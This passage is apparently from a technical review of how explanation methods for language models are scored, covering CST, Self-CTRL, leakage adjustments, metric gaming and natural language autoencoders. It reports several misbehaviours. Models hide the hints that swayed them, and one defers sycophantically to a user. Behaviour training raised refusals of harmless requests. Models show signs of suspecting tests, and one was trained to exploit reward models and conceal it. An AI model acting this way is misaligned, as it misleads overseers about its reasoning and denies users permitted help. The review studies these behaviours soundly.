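The 0.85 is a raw score, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. If a simulator without explanations would have scored 0.80 on the same cases, the normalized gain would be 0.25, but if it would have scored 0.50, the gain would be 0.70. The comparison with other explainers is more informative because it shows that OPeX's explanations led to better predictions of behaviour than the available alternatives.

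Malladi and Srivastava also ran studies with people, in which OPeX's explanations improved classification accuracy by 15% over "competent baselines". The 15% could be a relative increase or a number of percentage points, so someone who scored 60% with a baseline explanation would reach either 69% or 75%. Either improvement would be useful, and testing people gives better evidence that the explanations help them than a machine simulator's score does.

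### Getting a model to report what swayed it

OPeX leaves the task model unchanged, whereas Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the task model to write a more informative chain of thought about its own answers, so the explainer and the task model are the same network.

Most of their tests use cues, which are hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". A model may follow a hint like this and then write reasoning that never mentions it. Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) tries to correct this in five steps:

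1. The program makes pairs of inputs. One is a question with a cue, and the other is the same question without it.
2. The task model answers both, with a chain of thought.
3. The simulator reads the question with the cue, along with the model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the question without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the task model rewrites its own reasoning to be explicit about the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
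5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading original less likely.

The cycle runs for up to six rounds. Apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithm stable, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p_\theta(c^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\, R \log\left(1 - p_\theta(c^-, y^- \mid x)\right)$$

Here $c^+$ is a chain of thought that led to a correct prediction, $c^-$ is one that led to a wrong prediction, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are their answers. The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with one given only the answer.

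With the rewriting in step 4, training does not depend on a good explanation appearing by chance. Hase and Potts compared this method with reinforcement learning that sampled eight chains of thought per question and did no rewriting. The method with rewriting took two hours to reach a score that the other method took more than ten hours to reach. It also scored 81% on types of cue that were absent from training, compared with about 67% without rewriting. The average chain of thought grew from 137 to 187 words without rewriting, but stayed almost the same length with it. Longer reasoning probably tended to earn higher rewards, so training without rewriting favoured length as well as accuracy about the cue.

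These scores are G-means, a measure that combines the share of real cue influence the simulator detects with its rate of false alarms:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 35% of the time. A simulator that never reported an influence would be right 65% of the time, but its G-mean would be 0.

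CST worked very well on cues. On SNLI, a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. G-means rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The simulator that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning text. Prompting the model for better reasoning helped much less. Hase and Potts tried four prompts, including one that described the test, on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and the best prompt scored 25 points below CST.

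In one example from Hase and Potts, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a donut that her husband was saving for the morning, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered "no" and justified it by calling the offence minor. After training, it still answered "no", but in its reasoning it first argued for "yes" and then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". A simulator can now correctly infer that the model would answer "yes" without the hint. Hase and Potts did not try to stop the model from following hints, and in this example it deferred to the user both before and after training.

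A further experiment applied CST to more general counterfactuals. A language model was prompted to write related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different mixture of substances. The experiment used only questions where the task model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator would need the task model's reasoning to predict its answer. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and it didn't rise at all on the general-knowledge questions.

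The question format probably explains much of the difference. Every question had two possible answers, so from one accurate statement that a cue changed the answer, the simulator can infer what the answer would have been without the cue and get a perfect score. A question about different substances requires the simulator to apply the reasoning to a new case, so no single statement is enough.

CST's gains on cues came mostly from cues in favour of an answer, for which the G-mean rose from 34% to 72%. For cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect, it rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts suspect that the negative wording is the cause, because earlier language models handled negation badly. They also found that training a model on cues did not make it easier to simulate on general counterfactuals, or vice versa. CST therefore seems to have taught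 the models to report a particular kind of influence, with little sign that it gave them a general ability to describe their own reasoning.

### Training the description or the behaviour

When a model's stated rules don't match its responses, training can change either the rules or the responses to make them match. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can do either.

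Self-CTRL gives a model a request $x$ and samples a response $y$. Separately, it asks the model how it handles requests of that kind (question $q$) and samples a stated rule $m$. The model doesn't see the response when it writes the rule, or the rule when it writes the response. A score $c(m, y)$ records how well the two agree. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\nabla \log p(y \mid x) + \nabla \log p(m \mid q)\big)\, c(m, y)\right]$$

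The first part changes how the model responds, and the second changes how it describes itself. Pres and colleagues could use the first alone (behaviour training), the second alone (explanation training), or a mixture of both.

In the first experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 biased coins, each with its own probability of heads. Coins were used because an exact calculation can check a stated bias. For half of the coins, the model also learned to write down the probability. For the rest it saw only flips, and its stated probabilities were poor. Explanation training then used 40 of these remaining coins, rewarding the model for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. The fit between stated and actual frequencies on those 40 rose from an $R^2$ of −0.23, which is worse than giving the average for every coin, to 0.65. On the ten coins left out of explanation training, it reached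 0.64. A model taught the true probabilities of 90 coins scored 0.62 on the same ten, so rewarding the model for matching its own flips worked about as well as teaching it the true probabilities.

The second experiment was about refusals. Pres and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a rule describing how it handles each category of sensitive request, such as hate speech. To test the rules, they had another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, write 400 requests close to the line between harmful and harmless. Gemini then predicted whether Llama would refuse each one, with and without Llama's rule for that category.

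Before training, the rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse, with a normalized gain of −0.09. Explanation training raised the gain to 0.81, so the rules then removed 81% of Gemini's errors. In another test, Gemini read a rule and wrote one request that Llama should refuse according to the rule and one that it should accept. Llama refused 36% of the first kind before training and 92% afterwards, and it still accepted 99% of the second kind.

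Behaviour training had almost the opposite effect. Llama complied with 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, down from 15%. But the normalized gain was −0.29, meaning that Gemini made 29% more errors with the rules than without them. Llama also refused 10% of harmless requests from real users, up from 1%. Pres and colleagues call this shift small, but it is a tenfold increase. Mixed training gave intermediate results, with a normalized gain of 0.66 and compliance with 3.5% of the harmful requests.

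In one example, a university admissions officer asks the model to look through personal statements and point out minority applicants who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The untrained model's rule was that it would not produce content promoting discrimination, but it agreed to help. After behaviour training, it refused. After explanation training, it still agreed to help, but its rule now covered only a few severe harms, such as suicide instructions and recipes for explosives.

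The new rule describes the model more accurately because it leaves out the false claim that the model will refuse. But it isn't very informative, since someone who wants to know how the model handles discrimination would have to notice that the rule doesn't mention it. The model is also no safer in this case, although an auditor who compared the old and new rules might now spot the problem.

### Rules that fit everything

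A model can also agree with itself in useless ways. When Pres and colleagues rewarded this agreement without other safeguards, their models often ended up giving the same principle, "be safe", for every kind of request.

A rule such as "be safe" can score well whether the model refuses or complies, because the judge is given the rule and the response together. It can rate a refusal as the safe choice, or rate compliance as safe because the request was harmless. A simulator that has to predict the response in advance gets almost no help from "be safe", so a reward based on prediction would be harder to satisfy with such a vague rule. That reward would not rule out a model whose stated rule is to refuse everything and which always does so, since the rule predicts its responses perfectly even though the model is useless.

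Pres and colleagues combined several remedies. They prompt the model to state what it will generate, what it won't, and under what conditions, which makes it harder to answer with a slogan. Copies of the language model act as a jury, each judging by a different ethical theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about whether a response was "safe", so a vague rule gets a mixed verdict, but they should agree about whether it contained a recipe for explosives. When training changes the model's responses, another judge penalizes refusals that the stated rule does not call for, and the researchers keep training the model to follow ordinary instructions.

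These remedies can still fail if the training requests are too one-sided. For example, if all the requests are for cake recipes, the rules "I refuse dangerous requests" and "I refuse requests for instructions on making explosives" both predict compliance every time and get the same score. Only requests that the model might refuse can separate them. Pres and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3-8B, which complied so readily that the training data contained almost no refusals. They recommend adding requests until the data covers both sides of each rule. Even then, the method can only reward descriptions of behaviour that occurs during training, so it may miss rare failures. They also did not test it on requests designed to trick the model.

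Explanations can also be too specific. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanation-trained models on unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8, predicted what the models would do when the prompt changed. The untrained models' explanations did not help. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate, because they contained confident, detailed claims that were often wrong. A strong simulator can already make a good guess from the conversation alone, so relying on a wrong explanation can reduce its accuracy more. Training with a single weak simulator is therefore risky, because explanations that improve its predictions may not help a more capable one.

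### Better descriptions and easier models

A simulator's accuracy can rise because the explanations have improved or because the model has become easier to predict. Simulation gain helps to separate these, since by definition

$$\Delta\,\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} = \Delta\,\text{Acc}_{\text{without}} + \Delta\,\text{gain}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change over training. Suppose that accuracy with explanations goes from 75% to 85%, while accuracy without them goes from 70% to 80%. The gain was 5 points before training and is 5 points after it, so the explanations are no more useful than they were. The model has become easier to predict.

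Something like this happened in two of Hase and Potts's eight main comparisons of models before and after CST. On one set of ethical questions and one set of legal questions, the simulator that saw the model's reasoning became better at predicting its answers to general counterfactuals. But the simulator that never saw the reasoning improved too, because the model's answers had become more consistent. The reasoning text accounted for little of the improvement.

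Making a model easier to predict can be a sensible goal in itself, and researchers pursued it before they trained language models to explain themselves. Wu and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks with a penalty that grew with the length of the path a person would follow through a decision tree imitating the network. Lage and colleagues (2018) timed people as they worked out models' predictions, and used the times to search for accurate models that people could simulate quickly. Both groups deliberately changed the model, so their results apply to the new model and not to one already in use.

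However, the gain can rise because training changed the model itself. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Suppose that behaviour training turned an ordinary model into this one. An observer who hadn't been told the rule would wrongly expect the model to answer a history question about the bombing of Dresden that contains the word "bomb", while an observer who had been told it would always predict correctly whether the model refuses. The gain would therefore rise, even though training had made the model fit a strange rule and had not improved the description of the original model. Ruling this out requires comparing the model's responses to the same inputs before and after training.

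This comparison is unnecessary with a separate explainer such as OPeX, because training the explainer doesn't change the task model. When a model explains itself, the same weights produce both the explanations and the behaviour, so training one can change the other. CST counters this by also training the model to repeat its original answers to the changed questions, and Self-CTRL adds a penalty for drifting from the original responses. Neither method fully prevented change. CST usually lowered the models' task accuracy by 1 or 2 points, and even explanation training made Llama comply with somewhat fewer harmful requests.

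If the behaviour does drift during training, the explanations may still match it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on fixed explanations of how earlier versions of themselves had responded to changes in the input. The trained models' explanations often matched their current behaviour better than their original behaviour, even though the training examples described the original. Such explanations are useful to someone who will use the trained model, but they can be wrong about the earlier version.

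## How a score can rise without a better explanation

Training an explainer on a simulator's success can reward explanations that leak the label, and a simulator can also succeed by doing the task itself. Researchers have proposed corrections for both problems, but most have their own weaknesses.

### Codes between explainer and simulator

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treated an explanation as a message. An explainer picks a few words from a text, and a simple model called the layperson has to work out from those words which label a classifier gave the text. The score is the share of texts on which the layperson and the classifier agree. After scoring existing explainers in this way, they trained an explainer and a layperson together to minimize

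$$-\log p(\hat{y} \mid m) + \lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's label and $m$ is the message. The first term shrinks as the layperson gets better at recovering the label. In the second term, the explainer tries to predict the classifier's internal state $h$, which is meant to make the explainer's choice of words depend on how the classifier works.

An explainer that can see the label can do well on the first term by encoding the label in its message. In an example from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), the explainer picks out a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. A layperson that has learned this code always predicts the label correctly, but the code gives no information about why the classifier chose it. To guard against this, Treviso and Martins banned 127 very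 common words from the messages and usually hid the classifier's label from the explainer, which saw it only 20% of the time by the end of training.

The results differed between tasks. On film reviews, people who saw only the chosen words, about three per review, recovered the classifier's label 96.75% of the time, compared with 89.25% for the best of the other explainers. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the trained layperson recovered 93.5% of the labels, the highest rate for any explainer, but people recovered only 58%, the lowest. A private code between the explainer and the trained layperson would produce this pattern. Treviso and Martins concluded only that the task needs more sophisticated explainers.

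Even when an explanation helps people predict a classifier's output, it may do so by leaking the label. An explainer that has access to the label "negative" can pick the word "awful" from a review even if the classifier did not use that word. People can then guess the label from the word's ordinary meaning.

### Adjusting the gain for leakage

Hase and colleagues thought that good explanations often leak the answer, so they did not consider leakage a flaw. They estimated that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. Their leakage-adjusted score therefore includes leaking explanations but separates them from the rest.

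The simulator attempts each case three times: with the input alone, with the input and the explanation, and with the explanation alone. If it is right with the explanation alone, the case counts as leaking. The score is the average of the simulation gains in the two groups:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

Suppose that explanations leak in 80 of 100 cases and raise accuracy on those cases by 30 points, but lower accuracy on the other 20 cases by 10 points. The raw gain is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 points, but the adjusted gain is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points, because the adjustment gives the cases without leaks half of the weight instead of a fifth.

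This adjustment can change which explanations score higher. On the common-sense questions, the simulator's accuracy was 92.3% with explanations that one model wrote after choosing its answers, and 90.1% with human explanations of human answers. However, the adjusted gain was −1.3 points for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones.

Equal weighting makes the score noisy when nearly all explanations give away the answer. If 97% do, the other 3% determine half of the score. This may be why the best model on SNLI had an adjusted gain of 6.7 points with a margin of error of 4.5, even though the test set contained about 10,000 pairs.

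The sorting into groups is also imperfect, because it counts a lucky guess from the explanation as a leak and misses any leak that the simulator doesn't detect. Three of the researchers checked the sorting by doing the simulator's task themselves on 600 cases. They could recover the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulator had classified as not leaking. Asking people to rate the explanations would not have solved the problem, because crowdworkers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked.

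### Training with a penalty for leakage

Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that help a simulator without giving away the answer. For an input $x$, an explanation $e$ and the model's answer $\hat{y}$, the reward was

$$r = \alpha\, p(\hat{y} \mid x, e) - (1 - \alpha)\, p(\hat{y} \mid e)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the simulator assigns to the model's answer and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The explanation earns credit if the simulator can predict the answer from the input and explanation together, and loses credit if the explanation is enough by itself. The simulator trained alongside the model.

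The paper tests two ways of optimizing this, an approximate gradient and reinforcement learning. The table shows the adjusted gains in percentage points. In each pair, one model wrote its explanation without seeing its answer, and the other could see its answer while writing.

| Dataset and model | No simulability training | Approximate gradient | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, answer not given | −15.8 | −10.1 | −10.8 |
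| Sentence pairs, answer given | 4.3 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Common sense, answer not given | −7.1 | −6.3 | −5.0 |
| Common sense, answer given | −1.3 | 3.1 | −9.2 |

The approximate gradient reduced leakage. For the model in the last row, the share of explanations that gave away the answer fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. But only one of the four changes in adjusted gain under this method was statistically significant. That change was in the first row, where the explanations still had a negative score after training. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and Hase and colleagues advised caution about its results.

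An explanation can also earn the reward by giving only the answer's position in a list of options. Suppose a question asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the options are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation "it's the last option" gives the answer to anyone who has seen the options, but it avoids the leakage penalty because it is useless to someone who hasn't. Under the adjusted score, it would therefore count as helpful and free of leakage, although it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

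### An evaluator that has not learned the code

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies explainers that select the important parts of an input. Popular methods train such a selector together with a predictor that receives only the selected parts. The paper shows that this joint training lets the selector encode the prediction through which parts it selects.

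They proposed checking explanations with a separate model called EVAL-X. It trains on inputs with random parts hidden, paired with the true labels, so for any selection $S$ it approximates

$$p(y \mid x_S)$$

the probability of label $y$ given only the selected parts $x_S$. Commas are common in both positive and negative reviews, so a comma tells EVAL-X almost nothing about the label. If the selector has been using commas as a code, EVAL-X will do much worse than the predictor that learned the code. Jethani and colleagues also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor learns in the same way and so can't adapt to a code.

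This catches arbitrary codes, but Hsia and colleagues found a way around it with ordinary words. By their definition, an explanation encodes a prediction if its producer used only the predicted label and had no other access to the model. They built explanations of film-review classifications that fit this definition. For each review, they took the classifier's label and picked out the words with the highest ratio

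$$\frac{\text{frequency of the word under the predicted label}}{\text{frequency of the word under other labels}}$$

in the training data. The classifier was right on 92.5% of reviews. EVAL-X reached 83.7% from ten of these words and 92.4% from a hundred. Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so the explanations passed. A single word chosen in this way did not pass, since EVAL-X reached only 61.5%.

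When they could query EVAL-X, they needed only one word, because they could search the review for any word that made EVAL-X give the desired label. Without access to EVAL-X, they trained four approximations of it on the same data and combined their predictions by voting. Explanations built with these approximations passed on both of EVAL-X's measures when they had at least 50 words.

A list of negative words helps someone guess that a review is negative. But this method would produce the same list for any classifier that labelled the review negative, so the list can't show what is distinctive about this classifier.

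### When the simulator does the task itself

Even without leakage, a simulator that is good at the task may not need the explanation to predict the model's output. Treviso and Martins had a classifier sort news articles into world news and business, and gave the simulator ten randomly chosen words from each article. The simulator matched the classifier 92.4% of the time, compared with 97.6% with the best explainer. A few words were usually enough to identify the topic, which the classifier usually got right.

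Large language models are much more capable than that layperson and have learned many standard tasks in training. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used them as simulators to compare concept-based explanations. In a typical task, a classifier reads a short biography and predicts the person's occupation. The simulator reads a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each occupation. It may then get 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind them. It then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new biographies that come without explanations.

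With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, the main experiments covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7, a scale that would be impossible with people. The rankings of concept-extraction methods were fairly consistent. Non-negative matrix factorization, which describes the classifier's activations as sums of non-negative parts, ranked best. Two other factorization methods, PCA and SVD, ranked below giving no explanation.

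When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's score. ConSim suggests that the model was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts. The paper therefore also reports a test with names such as "Class_0" in place of "surgeon", so that the simulator would have to use the explanations, and in that test they clearly helped.

Two members of that team and other researchers repeated and extended the work in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They used six datasets and four simulators, and tested saliency maps and written rationales as well as concept explanations. They broadly reproduced the original ranking. With real class names, concept explanations usually added only one to three points for three of the simulators. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, generally did worse with explanations.

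### How a simulator can match errors it knows nothing about

Both studies balanced the classifier's correct and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal had done, so a simulator that solved the task perfectly would score only 0.5. But Poché and colleagues found that a simulator given only the task description and class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

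Let $a$ be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and $b$ the share of its errors. For a score of 0.7,

$$0.5a + 0.5b = 0.7$$

Since $a$ can't be more than 1, $b$ must be at least 0.4. In 100 cases, a simulator that matched all 50 correct outputs would still have to match 20 of the 50 errors. If it matched only 45 of the correct outputs, it would have to match 25 errors.

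The simulator had no information about this particular classifier, so the two probably make similar mistakes. For example, if a surgeon's biography mostly describes seeing patients, both might label the surgeon a physician. Some of the classifier's "errors" may also be mistakes in the dataset's labels. Balancing the cases therefore keeps the simulator from gaining an advantage by knowing the right answer, but it can still score well by making the same mistakes as the classifier.

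On IMDB film reviews, the simulators and the classifier didn't share errors. With only the class names, the simulators agreed with the true labels on more than 90% of reviews. Their agreement with the classifier stayed between 45% and 53%, with or without explanations. They were classifying the reviews themselves rather than predicting the classifier's outputs. Explicitly instructing a simulator to reproduce those outputs didn't help, and usually lowered its score across the datasets.

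Subtracting the score without explanations stops this shortcut from inflating the simulation gain. But it can't reveal differences between explanations that the simulator ignored. One method gave the concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for dentist in a task that involved distinguishing dentists, physicians and surgeons. Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against dentist and for physician. The first looks far more useful, but both methods had an average score of 0.712.

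Poché and colleagues' shortcut hypothesis is that simulators rely mainly on what they already know about the task, and that explanations change their predictions only a little. Predictions made from different prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time, which fits this hypothesis. Explanations also helped most with hard distinctions, such as those between anger, annoyance and neutral, where knowing the task is less useful. But the researchers acknowledged that their results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations might have contained little that the simulators didn't already know.

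### Hiding the class names brings leakage back

Replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0" prevents the simulator from doing the task directly, but only until it works out what "Class_0" means. To test whether explanations were revealing the meaning of these labels, Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose only concepts are the class names. It links "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon" and gives the simulator no other information about the classifier.

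This baseline beat every real method when the class names were hidden. Its average lead was 0.022 over the best of them, a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations using a few concepts at a time. Its lead over no explanation was 0.138. With the real class names visible, its lead over no explanation was only 0.002, which was not significant. The baseline had helped only by showing the simulator which class each hidden name stood for, so that the simulator could do the task itself.

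The sparse autoencoder's own advantage over no explanation was therefore about 0.116. Some of that may reflect real information about the classifier, but a concept such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" also makes it easy to guess which hidden class is "dentist", and the score doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each. This casts doubt on the clearest gains in the original ConSim experiments, which came from the tests with hidden names. The leakage adjustment wouldn't help, because it checks whether an explanation reveals the answer to a test case, and these test cases come without explanations.

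Replacing the class names in the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since synonyms and descriptions can reveal them too. Poché and colleagues instead recommend including the class-naming baseline in any test with hidden names, and crediting a method with explaining the model only if it beats that baseline. They also recommend novel or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from its training, and more test cases on which the task model is wrong. Researchers should use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each. They should also repeat the tests often enough to get stable estimates, and report effect sizes as well as significance.

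Including more of the classifier's errors in the test set would lower the score a simulator can get by solving the task itself. If the classifier were wrong on 80% of the cases, a simulator that always gave the right answer would score 0.2. But with only two classes, a simulator could score 0.8 by always giving the wrong answer, and it might learn to do so from examples with the same share of errors. Detecting this requires a baseline simulator that receives those examples without explanations.

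The findings are limited to simulators that had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations. Poché and colleagues also used datasets that were almost certainly in the simulators' training data, and they tested the class-naming baseline with only one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B.

### When the correction becomes a target

Tests that avoid simulators can be inflated too. ERASER, the benchmark with human-marked film reviews, includes a measure called comprehensiveness. It checks how much confidence the classifier loses in its label when the highlighted words are deleted:

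$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid x) - f(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } e)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's confidence and $e$ is the set of highlighted words. A companion measure, sufficiency, checks the classifier's confidence when it sees only those words.

Hsia and colleagues raised comprehensiveness without changing the classifier's predictions or explanations on the original reviews. Reviews with words deleted look different from normal ones, so they trained a detector to tell them apart. For a normal review, their program ran the classifier as usual. When the detector found that the highlighted words had been deleted, the program set the confidence in the original label to 0. With explanations from the classifier's attention, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. With randomly highlighted words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 of LIME, which had the best score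 without the detector.

Someone would have to add such a detector deliberately, but Hsia and colleagues argued that a useful benchmark should remain valid when people deliberately try to raise its score, because its purpose is to encourage them to try. Efforts to reduce errors on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, for instance, led to advances in computer vision. Hsia and colleagues saw failures like this one as a reason to keep improving the measures, and pointed out that researchers proposed and criticized many definitions of privacy before arriving at differential privacy.

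The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) gives a reason this can happen even to a valid score. Researchers validate the score on the explainers that exist at the time. If later explainers are built to raise the score, they may differ from the ones used for validation, and nobody knows whether a high score still means the same thing.

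A correction is easiest to game when the explainer trains against it directly, as with the leakage penalty, or when a developer can build a close copy of the evaluator, as with EVAL-X. One defence is to limit what the explainer can communicate, as Scaffold-Maximizing Training does, but this also makes it harder for the explainer to adapt to unusual cases. Another is to test the finished explainer with simulators that were not used in its training. This would expose an explainer that signals the answer with commas, but not one that signals it with words like "awful", which any new simulator would understand.

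A harder test would use two classifiers that give the same label to a review but different labels to an edited version of it. An explanation made from the label alone would be identical for both, so it could not help a simulator predict which one will change its answer.

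## Explaining a model's internal activations by reconstruction

Researchers have also used this kind of test to explain a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output. The explanation is still a text, and its score still depends on how well a second model can make predictions from it, but the second model now has to predict those numbers.

### Describing single neurons

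In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this for neurons in the language model GPT-2. A neuron is a unit that computes one number for each piece of text the model reads. One language model writes a short description of what makes the neuron active. A second language model, the simulator, uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on further text. The score measures how closely these predictions match the neuron's real activity. The neuron takes the place of the task model.

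Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning that Bills and colleagues gave about their own test. A description can score well because it names something that tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to, and it may then fail on different data. Suppose a neuron responds to French, and in the test data all the French passages are recipes and none of the English ones are. The description "cooking" would score highly, and nobody would notice the mistake until the neuron failed to respond to a recipe in English.

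Single neurons are also hard to describe, because each one usually helps represent many different concepts. An alternative is to describe the whole activation at once.

### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built autoencoders whose code is English text. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and they ran most of their tests on Claude's activations.

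A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the task model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with an activation $h$ inserted where a word would normally enter the network. It then writes a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only this text and outputs an estimate $\hat{h}(z)$ of the activation. The task model doesn't change.

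The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

so a text earns more the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. (In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this reward.) The reconstructor trains at the same time, by ordinary regression from texts to activations. Nobody has to label any activations, which matters because nobody knows what the right labels would be.

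The reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start before the reinforcement learning. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text, asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and trained both parts of the NLA on these guesses.

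A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. With the penalty, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(h, z)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\phi \,\Vert\, p_0\right)$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the verbalizer's current probabilities for possible next words, and $p_0$ is its probabilities just after the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The readable English therefore comes from the warm start and the penalty, not directly from the reconstruction reward.

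Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. If the NLA reconstructs them as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always giving the average scores 0.

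Like the normalized gain, the FVE is the share of a baseline's error that the explanation removes, but its baseline is a guess of the average activation instead of a simulator without explanations. The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Use in audits

The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from cases where they led researchers to findings that could be checked by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the answer was in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. They searched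 the training data and found such examples.

They also tested descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the description to match, then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, although the intervention worked only about half the time. This is stronger evidence than a good reconstruction, because editing the description changed the output in the expected way.

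Researchers also use these descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, since it might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, reports such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although Claude didn't mention a suspicion in any of them. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and below 1% for real conversations. A transcript counted if the description at any one of 50 randomly chosen positions mentioned an evaluation, so checking more positions would probably raise all three figures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the figures only to compare conditions.

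Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured evaluation awareness or left it unchanged, and pushing the model's activations towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only that a prompt looks artificial would respond in the same way, so these checks don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. The objection is sound, but an auditor could still use the measure to check whether a test looks different to the model from real use.

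The most direct test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide this. The training produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to find their common cause. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

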